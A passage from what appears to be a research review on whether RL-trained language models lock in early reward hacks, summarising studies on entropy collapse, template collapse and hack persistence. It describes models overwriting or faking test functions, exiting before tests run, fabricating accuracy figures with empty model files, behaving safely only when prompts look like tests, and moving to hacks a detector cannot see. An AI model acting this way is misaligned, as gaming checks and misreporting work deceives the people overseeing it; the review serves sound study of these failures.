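Rewards within a group can give an earlier warning, though not a reliable one. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen models on four tasks: choosing between slot machines, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a slippery grid called Frozen Lake, and a simulated online shop called WebShop. On the slot machines, the model at first reasoned in varied ways about what each option might pay. Later it repeated the same phrases and reached the same decision. Wang and colleagues named this pattern the Echo Trap. Training reinforces a way of reasoning that earned reward locally, the model repeats it, and the updates eventually become unstable.

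The spread of rewards within a group often fell before performance did. In one Frozen Lake run, the spread dropped sharply at update 40, and the average reward collapsed at update 90. On the slot machines, the spread reached its lowest point at about update 70, but the average reward kept improving until about update 120. In Sokoban, the spread and the average reward fell together near update 10, which left no time to react.

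The spread of rewards can fall because the policy is narrowing or because it now succeeds almost every time. When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. That is 0.50 at a 50% success rate and 0.22 at 95%. The spread can also stay wide after a policy has settled on a single strategy. For example, an agent that always tries the same route across slippery ice sometimes reaches the goal and sometimes falls into a hole.

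WebShop provides weak evidence against the claim that competence promotes lock-in. If the claim were true, this task should have been among the most vulnerable, because the model began with a high reward. Instead, both training algorithms improved the reward without a collapse, and Wang and colleagues suggest that knowledge from pretraining helped. But the WebShop model was also six times larger than the one used on the other tasks, and reward can improve steadily even if the policy loses variety.

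### Template collapse

An agent's reasoning can also stop depending on its situation while entropy stays high. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They split the overall variety of the reasoning $Z$ into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The first part, the mutual information $I(X;Z)$, measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input $X$ that prompted it. The second part, $H(Z \mid X)$, measures the variety among responses to the same input, and entropy logs track this part.

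Suppose an agent meets four equally common boards and has four equally likely texts for each. If every board has its own four texts, the entropy for a given board is 2 bits, and the mutual information between text and board is also 2 bits because the text identifies the board. If the agent draws from the same four texts on every board, the entropy for a given board is still 2 bits but the mutual information is zero, so the entropy log would look the same in both cases.

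To test whether a model's reasoning depends on its prompt, the researchers take a batch of reasoning texts and calculate the probability the model assigns to each text under every prompt in the batch. They then check how often the prompt that produced the text gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, a model whose reasoning ignores its input would score about 1.6%, the level of chance. The test reuses rollouts from training and needs no second model. One related estimate of mutual information correlated moderately with final performance (+0.39). Entropy had weak negative correlations with performance (−0.11 to −0.14), so treating high entropy as a sign of health would have been slightly misleading.

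The proposed cause is a weak reward signal. When all rollouts for a prompt earn similar rewards, the update is dominated by the entropy bonus and the penalty for drifting from the reference model, both of which ignore what the prompt contains. An entropy bonus, which Çağatan and Zhao tried in their gridworlds, can therefore keep entropy steady without preserving any useful variety.

Template collapse is a fault in the written reasoning, and an agent with this fault might still choose different moves on different boards, so the developer also has to count the moves.

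### Measure most often at the start

Much of the change in a model's weights also comes early. Runwal and colleagues followed two 8-billion-parameter models through 960 updates and found that most of the movement away from the starting weights happened in the first 200 to 400. In one model, the attention layers had covered 80% of their final distance by update 400. Steady movement in one direction would have covered 42% by then, and a random walk about 65%, so the change was moderately concentrated in the early updates.

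How far the weights move doesn't measure lock-in, or even learning. The same researchers applied reinforcement learning to versions of these models that had skipped an earlier stage of training on mathematics, code and science. The weights moved by nearly the same amount and along a similar curve, but performance improved far less. If weights and entropy both change fastest at the beginning, evaluating every few hundred updates may start after the policy has lost the alternatives.

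### Why narrowing is not by itself fixation

A policy that has found the best solution should also narrow, because trying anything else earns less reward. In the example of the hack with a head start, the entropy among strategies is about 0.2 bits both when the hack has 97% of the probability and later, when the better solution does. *CE-GPPO* (2025) found that high entropy helped early in training and that a gradual decline afterward improved performance further.

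Narrowing may also be harmless without being useful. All valid solutions to a Countdown puzzle are equally correct, so a policy that keeps only one loses no reward on that puzzle. But it does lose reward on puzzles where its most common openings fail. Zhou and Li found 33 puzzles that the policy had solved at update 50 but could not solve at update 275, even with 2,048 attempts at each.

Improvement does not always require narrowing, either. The OLMo-3 series went through two other stages of training before reinforcement learning. Across the stages, pass@1 rose from 45% to 61%, while the rate of distinct calculation sequences stayed at about 77%. The series differs from the Qwen models in too many ways to show which part of its training preserved the variety.

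Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) report two runs in *Echo Chamber* that show the difference between healthy and harmful narrowing. They pretrained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematics datasets, each with a recognisable solution format. During reinforcement learning, the models converged on a single format, usually within the first pass through the problems. In most runs, this was the format in which the model had been most accurate at the start.

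In the first run, the model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in a second, more accurate one, but it soon switched almost entirely to the second. The researchers then doubled the amount of the first format in the pretraining data. The new model started with a similar mixture and was again more accurate in the second format, but it converged on the first and ended with lower accuracy.

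Both policies narrowed, but only the second gave up a format that had been earning more reward, which fixation requires. This is one comparison between models of 150 million parameters, and it involves no reward hack. Entropy or format counts would show convergence in both runs. To tell the two runs apart, a developer has to record the average reward of each strategy, starting before the less common one disappears.

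## Follow individual hacks through training

A run's average reward can rise smoothly while the policy drops one hack and takes up another. A developer has to track each strategy separately to notice this, recording how often the policy tries it, when it first succeeds and what happens after it stops earning reward. A hack persists if the policy keeps using it after it stops earning reward, or after a strategy with higher reward has appeared in the rollouts. If the policy instead moves to whatever earns reward, it has switched. Only persistence supports the claim that agents fixate on early hacks, and some runs show neither pattern.

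### Label, date and repeat

The dataset behind *SimHack* contains 325 training runs on programming problems, with every rollout labeled as hack, correct or other. In most of the runs, the model can supply its own version of the function that tests its code. A rollout counts as a hack if that function approves a program that fails the hidden tests, or if the solution is correct but the function would also approve a placeholder that always returns zero. In the remaining runs, the prompt shows a few example tests, and a rollout counts as a hack only if its program passes all of them and none of the hidden tests. A program that passes the examples but only some of the hidden tests is labeled "other". This strict rule misses mild special-casing, but it rarely labels an honest bug as a hack.

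A looser rule often counts honest errors as hacks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measured hacking by the difference between the scores from a weak checker and a secure one. Many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the weak checker missed.

Researchers also date hacks differently. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which trained models against language-model judges, dates a loophole from the first of two consecutive evaluations at which its share of outputs is at least 5 percentage points above its level before training. Subtracting the starting level keeps the judge's initial errors from counting as learned hacks. *SimHack* dates a hack from when half of all rollouts are hacks. A slowly growing hack could meet one definition long before the other, so a full curve of each strategy's frequency is more useful than any single date. The first rewarded rollout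 is worth recording separately, because a policy may try a hack many times before it works.

These dates also vary between runs. *SimHack* repeated each of eight training recipes ten times with different random seeds. Within a recipe, the median start of hacking in five runs differed from the median in the other five by 24% on average. *Steering RL Training* also calls multiple seeds critical for judging interventions. Ideally the starting models vary too, since 33 of the main runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* share only three starting policies. In *SimHack*, a policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to become dominated by hacking, so measuring the starting frequency can't replace following the run.

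### A hack that fails, fades and returns

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) followed one exploit through three stages. They used GRPO to train two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. Code that ran earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned 3 more. The models could overwrite the test function, although they were not prompted to do so. Each run lasted 200 updates, with 256 rollouts per update.

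For roughly the first 10 updates, the models rewrote the tests in many rollouts but gained little, because they wrote real checks that their own solutions failed. In one rollout at update 5, Phi-4-mini's solution to a string puzzle gave the right answer on a case where its own check expected the wrong one. From about update 10 to 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then went back to rewriting tests, but now the test function only printed a message that all tests had passed. This version worked and became dominant. Wu and Tang saw the same sequence with five seeds for each model.

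They attribute the return to hacking to a shortage of reward from honest solutions, and they tested this explanation. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to the hack, but Llama, which solved fewer problems, did. They also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. Both models went back to hacking sooner when the limit was lower.

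Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much simpler setting. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write short texts under stated rules and secretly rewarded the word "silver". The word appeared in half of all outputs after 38 updates when the stated task was nearly impossible, and after 47 to 51 updates when the model had already mastered it. When the task was difficult but the model could still improve at it, this took 58 to 77 updates. Hacking therefore spread fastest when the model could gain little or no further reward from the stated task.

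Wu and Tang suggest that the models also learned what a passing output looks like during the honest phase, which made the later hack more effective. A simpler possibility is that rewrites that only print a message were rare at first and grew more common from their first few successes, without any help from the honest phase. Counting these rewrites separately from those with real checks, starting at the first update, would help decide between the two explanations.

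Either way, the policies in these runs switched strategies, dropping a form of hacking that wasn't rewarded and later dropping honest work when a working hack earned more. A model that solves 15% of problems would average just under 1 point even if all its code ran, while a working hack earns 3.5. Unlike the weaker chess specialists, the policies also returned to an idea that had failed earlier, in a form that worked.

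The behavior that remained at the end looks more like persistence. Wu and Tang tested the trained models on new problems with the test function locked, a setup similar to Luchins's extinction problem.

| Model and training | Hack rate when it can edit the tests | Problems solved when it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, tests editable | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, editable, with mitigation | 24.9% | 12.0% |
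| Phi-4-mini, tests locked throughout | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tests editable | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, editable, with mitigation | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tests locked throughout | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Phi-4-mini solved almost nothing once its hack stopped working, while a copy trained without the loophole solved 15%. But that copy had spent 200 updates practising honest solutions, so the gap reflects both a lingering habit and missed practice. The untrained model's score would help separate the two effects, as would further training with the tests locked.

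The mitigation in the table uses the model's internal activations. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences about non-coding situations, one taking a shortcut and one not, and averaged the difference in activations between them. During training, a rollout that scored above its group's average on this "shortcut" measure lost part of its reward before GRPO calculated the advantages. Much of the ability to solve tasks honestly survived, which fits the view that the policies had abandoned honest work because it earned less reward.

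A hack can also disappear and return for less informative reasons. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes several long runs at the UK AI Security Institute in which a model learned to hack, fell to almost no reward, then learned to hack again more reliably. The researchers don't know why. This looks like unstable training, because the reward collapsed along with the hack and so the model had not switched to a better policy.

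### Models that barely learn to hack

EleutherAI's researchers, by contrast, wanted a model that learned to hack so that they could study how to detect it. They built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed checker. Some exploits were trivial, such as adding a particular string as a comment. Others required the submitted code to alter the inputs the checker used to compute its expected answers. The problem descriptions contained hints, disguised as specifications or error messages, from which a model could in principle deduce the exploit.

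EleutherAI trained Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning and found little hacking unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits. Changing the number of turns, the mix of exploits and the training settings had little effect. In one example run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of the rise in measured hacking came from the honest but faulty programs.

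The group then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each succeeded on about 35% of the test problems. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen3 fell below 5%. The models were about equally able to find the hacks, but GPT-OSS was much more inclined to use them. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3's tendency to hack doesn't readily transfer from one problem to another.

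That can't be a general resistance to hacking in Qwen3 models, the family *SimHack* used, because Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up hacking 79% and 75% of the time in Wu and Tang's environment. One trick works on every problem there, so each success makes the model more likely to use it on the others. EleutherAI's exploits differ from problem to problem, so a policy that has learned one still has to find the next. This would explain both results, though the environments differ in other ways too.

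The ranking of model families also changes between experiments. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo and GPT-OSS models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three hacks, then trained them on programming problems without mentioning the hacks in the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to hack with both seeds, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Yet in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied environments, and GPT-OSS 120b found hacks fairly easily without being fine-tuned on such documents.

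No hack became established in EleutherAI's Qwen3 runs, so they don't show a model either persisting with a hack or switching to another. They are still useful for judging the claim about competence. A model's general coding ability, its ability to find a hack when asked, and the rate at which it samples the hack unprompted are different quantities, and only the last enters the training equation.

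### Close the loophole and keep training

The clearest test of persistence is to stop rewarding an established hack. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter coding model. Its training tests were incomplete and had three known exploits: an object that compares as equal to anything, a command that ends the program before the tests run, and a file that changes the test report. A rollout counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on these tests and below 10% on a complete set. The first sustained hack rate above 25% came at about update 164. Near update 180, when the rate was 40%, the researchers copied the model and continued training each copy under a different reward.

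| Reward after update 180 | What happened to hacking |
|---|---|
| Two of the three exploits blocked | The remaining exploit reached 49–61% of rollouts within 60 updates |
| Complete tests | Fell to 6% within 20 updates, then to 3% |
| Random numbers | Fell to 4–7% |
| Complete tests for 80 updates, then the original tests | Returned to 25% within 22 updates |

When the researchers blocked any two of the three exploits, the policy switched to the one left open. Under the complete tests, it quickly stopped hacking, and the share of fully correct solutions recovered towards 49%. The policy could still reach honest solutions after learning to hack, and it had no strong habit of hacking once the reward stopped. In this respect, it was more like Crooks and McNeil's students after five training problems than like Luchins's participants.

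The random-reward copy is a training counterpart of the control Steele and colleagues used with students. Random rewards give no strategy an average advantage, so the training equation does not predict the fall in hacking. Noise may have caused the fall by damaging the policy generally, which makes this branch hard to interpret.

When training rewarded hacking again, hacking returned about 7.5 times as fast as it had first developed. Beigi and colleagues link this to a capability that survives training on honest rewards. When they asked the model to assess fixed examples of hacked solutions, it still recognised how the tests could be fooled almost as often as before. Their explanation may be right, but the fast return doesn't require it, because hacking never fell to zero. Under the equation Reflection AI used for growing behaviours, a hack that starts at 3% reaches 25% about 7.5 times as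 fast as one that starts at 0.4%, so the difference in starting rate could explain the whole speed-up. A fair test would compare this model with one that has never had this training but already hacks in 3% of its attempts.

This experiment shows that training on honest rewards can hide a hack without removing it, but it does not show fixation at any point. While the loophole was open, the policy passed up to 86% of the incomplete tests, compared with a peak of 49% on the complete ones, so hacking earned more reward.

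A closed-loophole test is valid only if the developer has really closed the loophole. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) added successive rules to ban the exploits that a model found in simulated regulations. In environments about drug patents and credit cards, the model kept the same underlying exploit because it still earned reward, and adjusted it to the wording of each new rule. Someone reading only the wording might mistake this for switching to a new hack. Penalties can also leave some hacks available. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), policies penalised for hacks that a detector could see moved to hacks that it couldn't.

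Instructions are even less effective at closing a loophole. Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added a prompt that forbade hacking in strong terms. The hack rate and the reward both dipped, but soon rose again. Because the hack still earned reward, this result doesn't show whether the policy would have kept using it without that reward.

### Exploits learned by reward and by imitation

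The best evidence for persistence comes from *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It placed models in four environments with loopholes:

- Models could comply with safety rules only when a prompt's style suggested a test.
- Models graded their own answers under occasional audits, and could claim to be right every time.
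- A word-overlap score for summaries rewarded copying text.
- Code submissions included a score field that the model could edit.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* also describes how the exploits began. In the environments with test-like prompts and self-grading, models found the exploit by chance, were rewarded and then used it more. In the summary environment, gaming the overlap score earned reward from the start and became dominant without a chance discovery. An early lead is therefore a natural explanation for the summary exploit, while the other two had to grow from occasional successes.

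The researchers also passed exploits to student models by training them to imitate the outputs of a teacher that had learned to cheat. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning were more persistent than those learned by imitation. This suggests that rewarding a model for an exploit can entrench it more than showing it the exploit, much as Schwartz argued about rewarded key sequences.

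The result may instead arise because reinforcement learning made the exploit more frequent, or the alternatives rarer, before corrective training began. To isolate the effect of reward, a developer would match the two models on exploit rate and on how often they sample honest answers, then apply the same corrective training to both. Even then, an exploit that persisted would count as fixation only if the honest answers earned more reward.

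In the same work, IBM Research also reported that models that had learned one exploit often discovered others more quickly. This counts against fixation, because if a first hack normally stopped a model from searching, it should have delayed the next discovery.

### Better-paid hacks, taken and missed

The most direct evidence on the claim comes from runs in which one hack competes with a better one, but there are few of these. In the *SimHack* runs with visible examples, many early programs passed the examples because they were roughly right, and only a few contained hard-coded answers, yet hard-coding came to dominate. Both kinds of program get full marks when they pass, so hard-coding probably spread because it passes more reliably, or because learning it on one problem carries over to others. Beigi and colleagues saw a similar sequence before they changed any rewards. Programs that satisfied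 the weak tests and part of the complete tests became more common for a while, then outright hacks replaced them. In both studies, the policy switched from a common way of satisfying weak tests to one that had been rarer.

Yudelson and Ivanov report the closest case to a missed hack. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese open model, on programming environments designed to need many different exploits. In one environment, the tests varied so much from task to task that the researchers expected no single hack to work on all of them. Both models found one anyway, which was to replace the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success.

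This universal hack had not become dominant when training ended. GPT-OSS mostly overwrote the tests or read out the expected answers, and Kimi mostly typed the expected answers into its code. Overwriting and reading out are not possible on every task, so the universal hack should get more reward on average unless it requires longer outputs, which training slightly penalised. Both models had sampled it, so training could have reinforced it.

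Whether this was fixation depends on whether the universal hack was still spreading. Suppose the usual hacks work on 80% of tasks and the universal one works on all of them. Under the plain gradient equation, with the learning rate from the earlier worked example, the universal hack takes about 2,700 updates to grow from 1% of attempts to half, or about 330 if it starts at 10%. GRPO's rescaling would probably shorten both times. Ordinary slow growth could therefore also explain why a better hack is still rare at the end of a run. Yudelson and Ivanov think the universal hack might have taken over with more training. Plotting its share of attempts over the last few hundred updates would show whether it was rising, level or disappearing.

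Their tests on new environments come closer to the Einstellung effect, because they concern what a trained model does within a single attempt. The models often tried the first exploit they thought of and stopped, even when it didn't work. In a number-guessing environment, both models took the highest-reward action when they came across it but rarely explored enough to find it. In a maze, the model could search the file system for the reward function. It rarely did, but when it did, it exploited the function successfully.

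The better option was thus within the models' ability, but they missed it. The results don't show that their earlier hacks caused this. The untrained models attempted hacks less often, so they may have missed the same options just as often. The length penalty may also have taught the models to stop searching early, whatever they had found. A developer could reuse the earlier test with frozen weights here, disabling the exploit that the model usually tries first and checking whether it then finds the better one much more often.

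## Vary prior experience and see whether fixation follows

Earlier skill explains a missed solution only if a similar solver without that skill finds the solution. Luchins could leave out the training problems, but nobody can remove pretraining from a finished language model, so researchers have varied experience in other ways. Some have trained agents from scratch. Others have started reinforcement learning from models with more or less pretraining, changed the fine-tuning between pretraining and reinforcement learning, or put a record of earlier successes in the prompt.

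### Agents that start from scratch

Leike and colleagues trained two agents on the original gridworlds. Each was a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units that received the board as a grid of numbers and had no earlier training. Both still learned to take the short path in Absent Supervisor when no supervisor was present, and to go back and forth on an arrow tile in Boat Race. Pretrained competence is therefore not necessary for either exploit.

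The two agents also learned by different rules. A2C is a policy-gradient method, like GRPO. Rainbow estimates how much reward each move will lead to and usually picks the move with the highest estimate. It began by moving entirely at random, and the share of random moves fell steadily to 1% over the first 900,000 of its million training steps. Rainbow therefore doesn't commit early, and its updates don't multiply a strategy's advantage by the probability of using that strategy. It still learned the exploits, so neither competence nor this multiplication, which amplifies early leads, is needed to explain them. In Boat Race, the most likely common cause is that shuttling is easier to learn than laps.

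None of this shows whether competence makes an exploit harder to leave, because leaving either exploit would not have raised the observed reward. Island Navigation is more informative because its goal gives far more reward than the water. A2C and Rainbow, which started without pretraining, both learned to reach the goal after stepping into the water more than 100 times, while most of the pretrained models in the 2026 study ended up in the water. Taken alone, this comparison favours the claim that pretrained competence causes fixation.

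But too many other things differ. A million steps contain at least 10,000 episodes, and an agent moving at random takes any particular four-move route about once in 256 attempts, so it was likely to find the goal early by chance. Leike and colleagues also tuned their agents heavily to maximise reward, and they dropped the worst quarter of the 20 runs in each environment. They say A2C was unstable because its entropy occasionally collapsed. Some agents without pretraining may therefore have locked in too, and the published averages would leave them out.

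### Reinforcement learning from earlier checkpoints

A cleaner method is to start the same training from several stages of one model's pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies (checkpoints) along the way. They then applied GRPO to each checkpoint on grade-school mathematics problems, with 32 rollouts per problem. Besides the reward for a correct answer, the model could earn 0.1 for formatting its answer correctly.

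After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO could raise pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%, but some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve. In one of these, the reward on held-out problems never rose above the 0.1 awarded for format, pass@1 barely moved, and pass@32 fell. Another run from the same checkpoint with a different random seed learned to solve problems. This sensitivity to the seed disappeared from 10 billion tokens onwards.

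Here the less competent starting models were the ones that sometimes settled for a small, easy reward, and more pretraining fixed the problem. The gridworld claim predicts the opposite. The designers meant to reward formatting, so it isn't a reward hack, but it was a small early reward next to a much larger one. The failure is also hard to classify because the lucky and unlucky runs had nearly identical rewards on their training problems, so the unlucky policy wasn't missing any reward there. It may have learned something specific to those problems that didn't carry over to new ones.

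Bansal and colleagues also compared two ways of making a starting model more competent. On harder competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model started with higher accuracy than the 1-billion-parameter model but gained no more from GRPO. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain. This fits the pattern in chess, where knowing the ideas behind the better move kept players from fixating on the familiar one. It also suggests that model size is a poor measure of competence.

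### Reinforcement learning after different fine-tuning

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked examples. This stage is also prior experience, and varying it takes much less compute than varying pretraining.

Bansal and colleagues found that a model's prior training can determine whether its policy narrows during reinforcement learning. When they applied GRPO directly to a pretraining checkpoint, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose. When they first fine-tuned the same checkpoint on one worked solution per problem, GRPO still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that imitation, rather than reinforcement learning, limits exploration in the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. This may explain part of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, because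 different studies start from models with different training histories.

Aphale and Liu (2026) varied the amount of imitation in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They fine-tuned two coding models on 5,000 problems with solutions written by a Gemini model, stopping after 1 to 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each checkpoint for 400 GRPO updates with groups of eight.

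For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, more imitation raised the score before reinforcement learning but lowered it afterward. Peak pass@10 during GRPO fell from 81% for the least fine-tuned checkpoint to 48% for the most fine-tuned one, which peaked at update 50 instead of 250. Pass@1 before GRPO had a correlation of −0.75 with the later peak, and the checkpoint with the best initial score was the worst one to train further.

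This is the strongest evidence for the claim among the fine-tuning studies, since the models that looked most skilled at the start did worst. But the policies did not settle on a rewarded behaviour, as a policy stuck on a hack would. By update 200 the Qwen policy solved only 2% of problems per attempt. At that rate, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so GRPO gets no signal from them.

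The 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not show the reversal. Its checkpoints kept the same ranking after GRPO, though the differences between them shrank. Its entropy fell only to 0.185 nats, compared with 0.12 for Qwen, so the two models differed in how far imitation had narrowed their outputs as well as in size and family. Aphale and Liu measured performance on only 40 problems, so the individual percentages are rough.

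The content of the imitation matters as well as the amount. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 50,000 recordings of an agent working in a computer terminal. The standard method trains the model to predict only the agent's commands, while the alternative also trains it to predict what the terminal prints in response. Both versions see the same text. The researchers then trained both with the same GRPO procedure and tested them on 89 other terminal tasks, with these results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

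| What the model learned to predict | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@1 after | Pass@16 before GRPO | Pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 9.2% | 12.3% | 24.7% | 23.6% |
| Commands and their results | 7.9% | 11.0% | 22.5% | 27.0% |

Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 3.1 points in both versions of the model. It lowered pass@16 slightly in the version that had only imitated commands and raised it by 4.5 points in the one that had also learned their consequences. The final gap of 3.4 points is a little under two standard errors, so it could be partly due to chance. At 4 billion parameters, the version that had also learned consequences scored higher at every number of attempts, by 1.1 to 1.6 points.

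The version that predicted results also kept more entropy during GRPO. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this explained its advantage by raising the other version's sampling temperature until the entropies matched. No score changed by more than 0.7 points and the model solved no additional tasks, so the useful variety was in which commands the policy considered.

Together, these studies separate two kinds of experience that "competence" can refer to. Long practice at reproducing one set of solutions can leave a policy with few alternatives, much as forty water-jar problems did for Crooks and McNeil's students. Knowledge of what different actions do seems to keep alternatives available. None of the studies offered the model a reward hack, so they concern lock-in and don't show whether the same holds when the first behavior to earn reward is an exploit.

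### The same pretraining with very different exploit rates

Reward hacks do appear in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which compares two models that share a pretraining stage. The benchmark gives an agent a command line and files to do multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data and training a model on it, or finding the cause of a fault in a large log. Shortcuts are available in the environment. For example, one grading script checks that a report contains three accuracy figures and that a model file exists, but doesn't open the file. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script, made up plausible figures and submitted an empty file.

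DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The gap was similar in all four task families, with R1-Zero between 12.1% and 15.8% and V3 never above 0.8%.

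Two models with the same pretraining differ 23-fold in how often they hack, so pretrained competence alone does not determine the rate. Thaman calls the comparison observational because all of the later training differs, which leaves the cause unclear. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to look for shortcuts, or fine-tuning may have taught V3 to avoid shortcuts that the pretrained model would have taken. Testing the pretrained model that both came from would help separate these explanations.

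The other eleven models in the benchmark give little support to the idea that more skilled models hack more. OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% of the tasks and exploited shortcuts in 11.8% of cases, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% with no exploits. Across all 13 models, the published success and exploit rates correlate at only about 0.26.

Thaman also made the honest work harder while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. The typical honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23, and exploit rates rose in every model, from 13.9% to 22.3% in R1-Zero and from 0% to 1.2% in Opus 4.5. A model is in effect less competent at a harder task, so this suggests that models hack more when they lack the skill to solve a task honestly, as they did in Wu and Tang's training runs. The longer tasks also gave models more chances to hack, which could account for part of the rise.

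The benchmark doesn't test fixation. It records whether a run used a shortcut, and the agents received no reward for their choices. A model that takes the easy route to a passing score could not score higher by finding another route.

### Experience placed in the context

Another group of experiments gives the model its experience as text, in the conversation or in files that it reads before acting, without changing its weights. These experiments resemble Luchins's more closely than reinforcement learning does, since in his a person solved a few problems in one sitting and then met a changed one. Psychologists call the resulting habit a mental set. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025), by Haq and colleagues, applied the idea to language models on reasoning benchmarks, and later experiments applied it to agents.

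Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted a card-sorting test in which the correct rule changes without warning. An agent handled a series of scheduling requests using three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at a time, and tools from the other groups returned only a failure message. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. The run then split into three copies. In the control, group B kept working. In the second copy, group A started working again. In the third, group C worked for the first time. Ye ran this 16 times for each of four models. The table shows how often each model completed a request in the 25 turns after the split.

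| Model | Capability index | B keeps working | Back to A | On to C | Turns without the working group, on to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44 | 94% | 75% | 66% | 34% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 36 | 80% | 74% | 39% | 57% |

Gemini's 39% can't be attributed entirely to rigidity, because the same model reached only 80% in the control, where nothing changed. All four models did worst when they had to find group C. Any agent that had tried C earlier had seen it fail, so these agents resemble the chess specialists who dismissed a plan that had failed before.

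The more capable models omitted the working tools less often. GPT-5.5 did so without really switching, because it usually called several groups on the same turn. Only about a quarter of its calls went to group C after the change. It used the same combination of groups throughout a phase in only 9% of cases, compared with 50% to 66% for the other models. This habit takes extra calls, but it means the model keeps trying alternatives. The link to capability is tentative because the comparison covers only four models, each from a different developer, but it runs against the idea that more competent agents fixate more.

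### Experience that becomes out of date

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) give the best-controlled demonstration of fixation in language models. They built small calendar, task-list and mail services, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar called the people at a meeting "attendees" and the other called them "guests". An agent first completed a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and then received a second task of the same kind. In one condition the service stayed the same, in another it changed between the tasks without notice, and in a third the agent did only the second task. They tested six models and made every change in both directions.

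| Documentation of the current service | No earlier task | Earlier task, same version | Earlier task, other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out what some values mean | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

With complete documentation, agents new to the task nearly always succeeded, while agents with one earlier success that was now outdated failed more than half the time. Agents whose experience was still valid always succeeded, so the longer conversation did not cause the failures. Agents with outdated experience still failed about half the time when the tool's own description listed the new field name. At most 6% of them searched the documentation before acting. Among agents without experience, 70% searched it first when the meaning of a number had changed, and all did when only the documentation listed the fields.

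More experience made the failure more common. Success after a silent change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten, while agents with valid experience stayed between 97% and 100%. Crooks and McNeil found a similar decline in people as the number of training problems grew.

This design meets the main requirements of the human experiments. The agent's goal was to carry out the user's request, and the solution it missed served that goal better. Otherwise identical agents without the prior experience found that solution. The agents could also correct the mistake, and did so in 94 of the 97 runs where they used the old form and then looked at what the service had stored. In most runs that used the old form, the agent never looked, because the service accepted the outdated request with the same message as a correct one. As with the chess moves that were good but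 not the best, nothing prompted the solver to search again.

Xu and colleagues note the resemblance to the Einstellung effect but make no claim about a shared mechanism. Their result shows that one or a few successes can stop a model from checking for something better, which supports the general idea that success can suppress search. But those successes were recent and with the same tool, and every agent they compared had the same pretraining, so the result provides little evidence about whether a more capable model is more prone to this.

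### Seeing a cheat accepted

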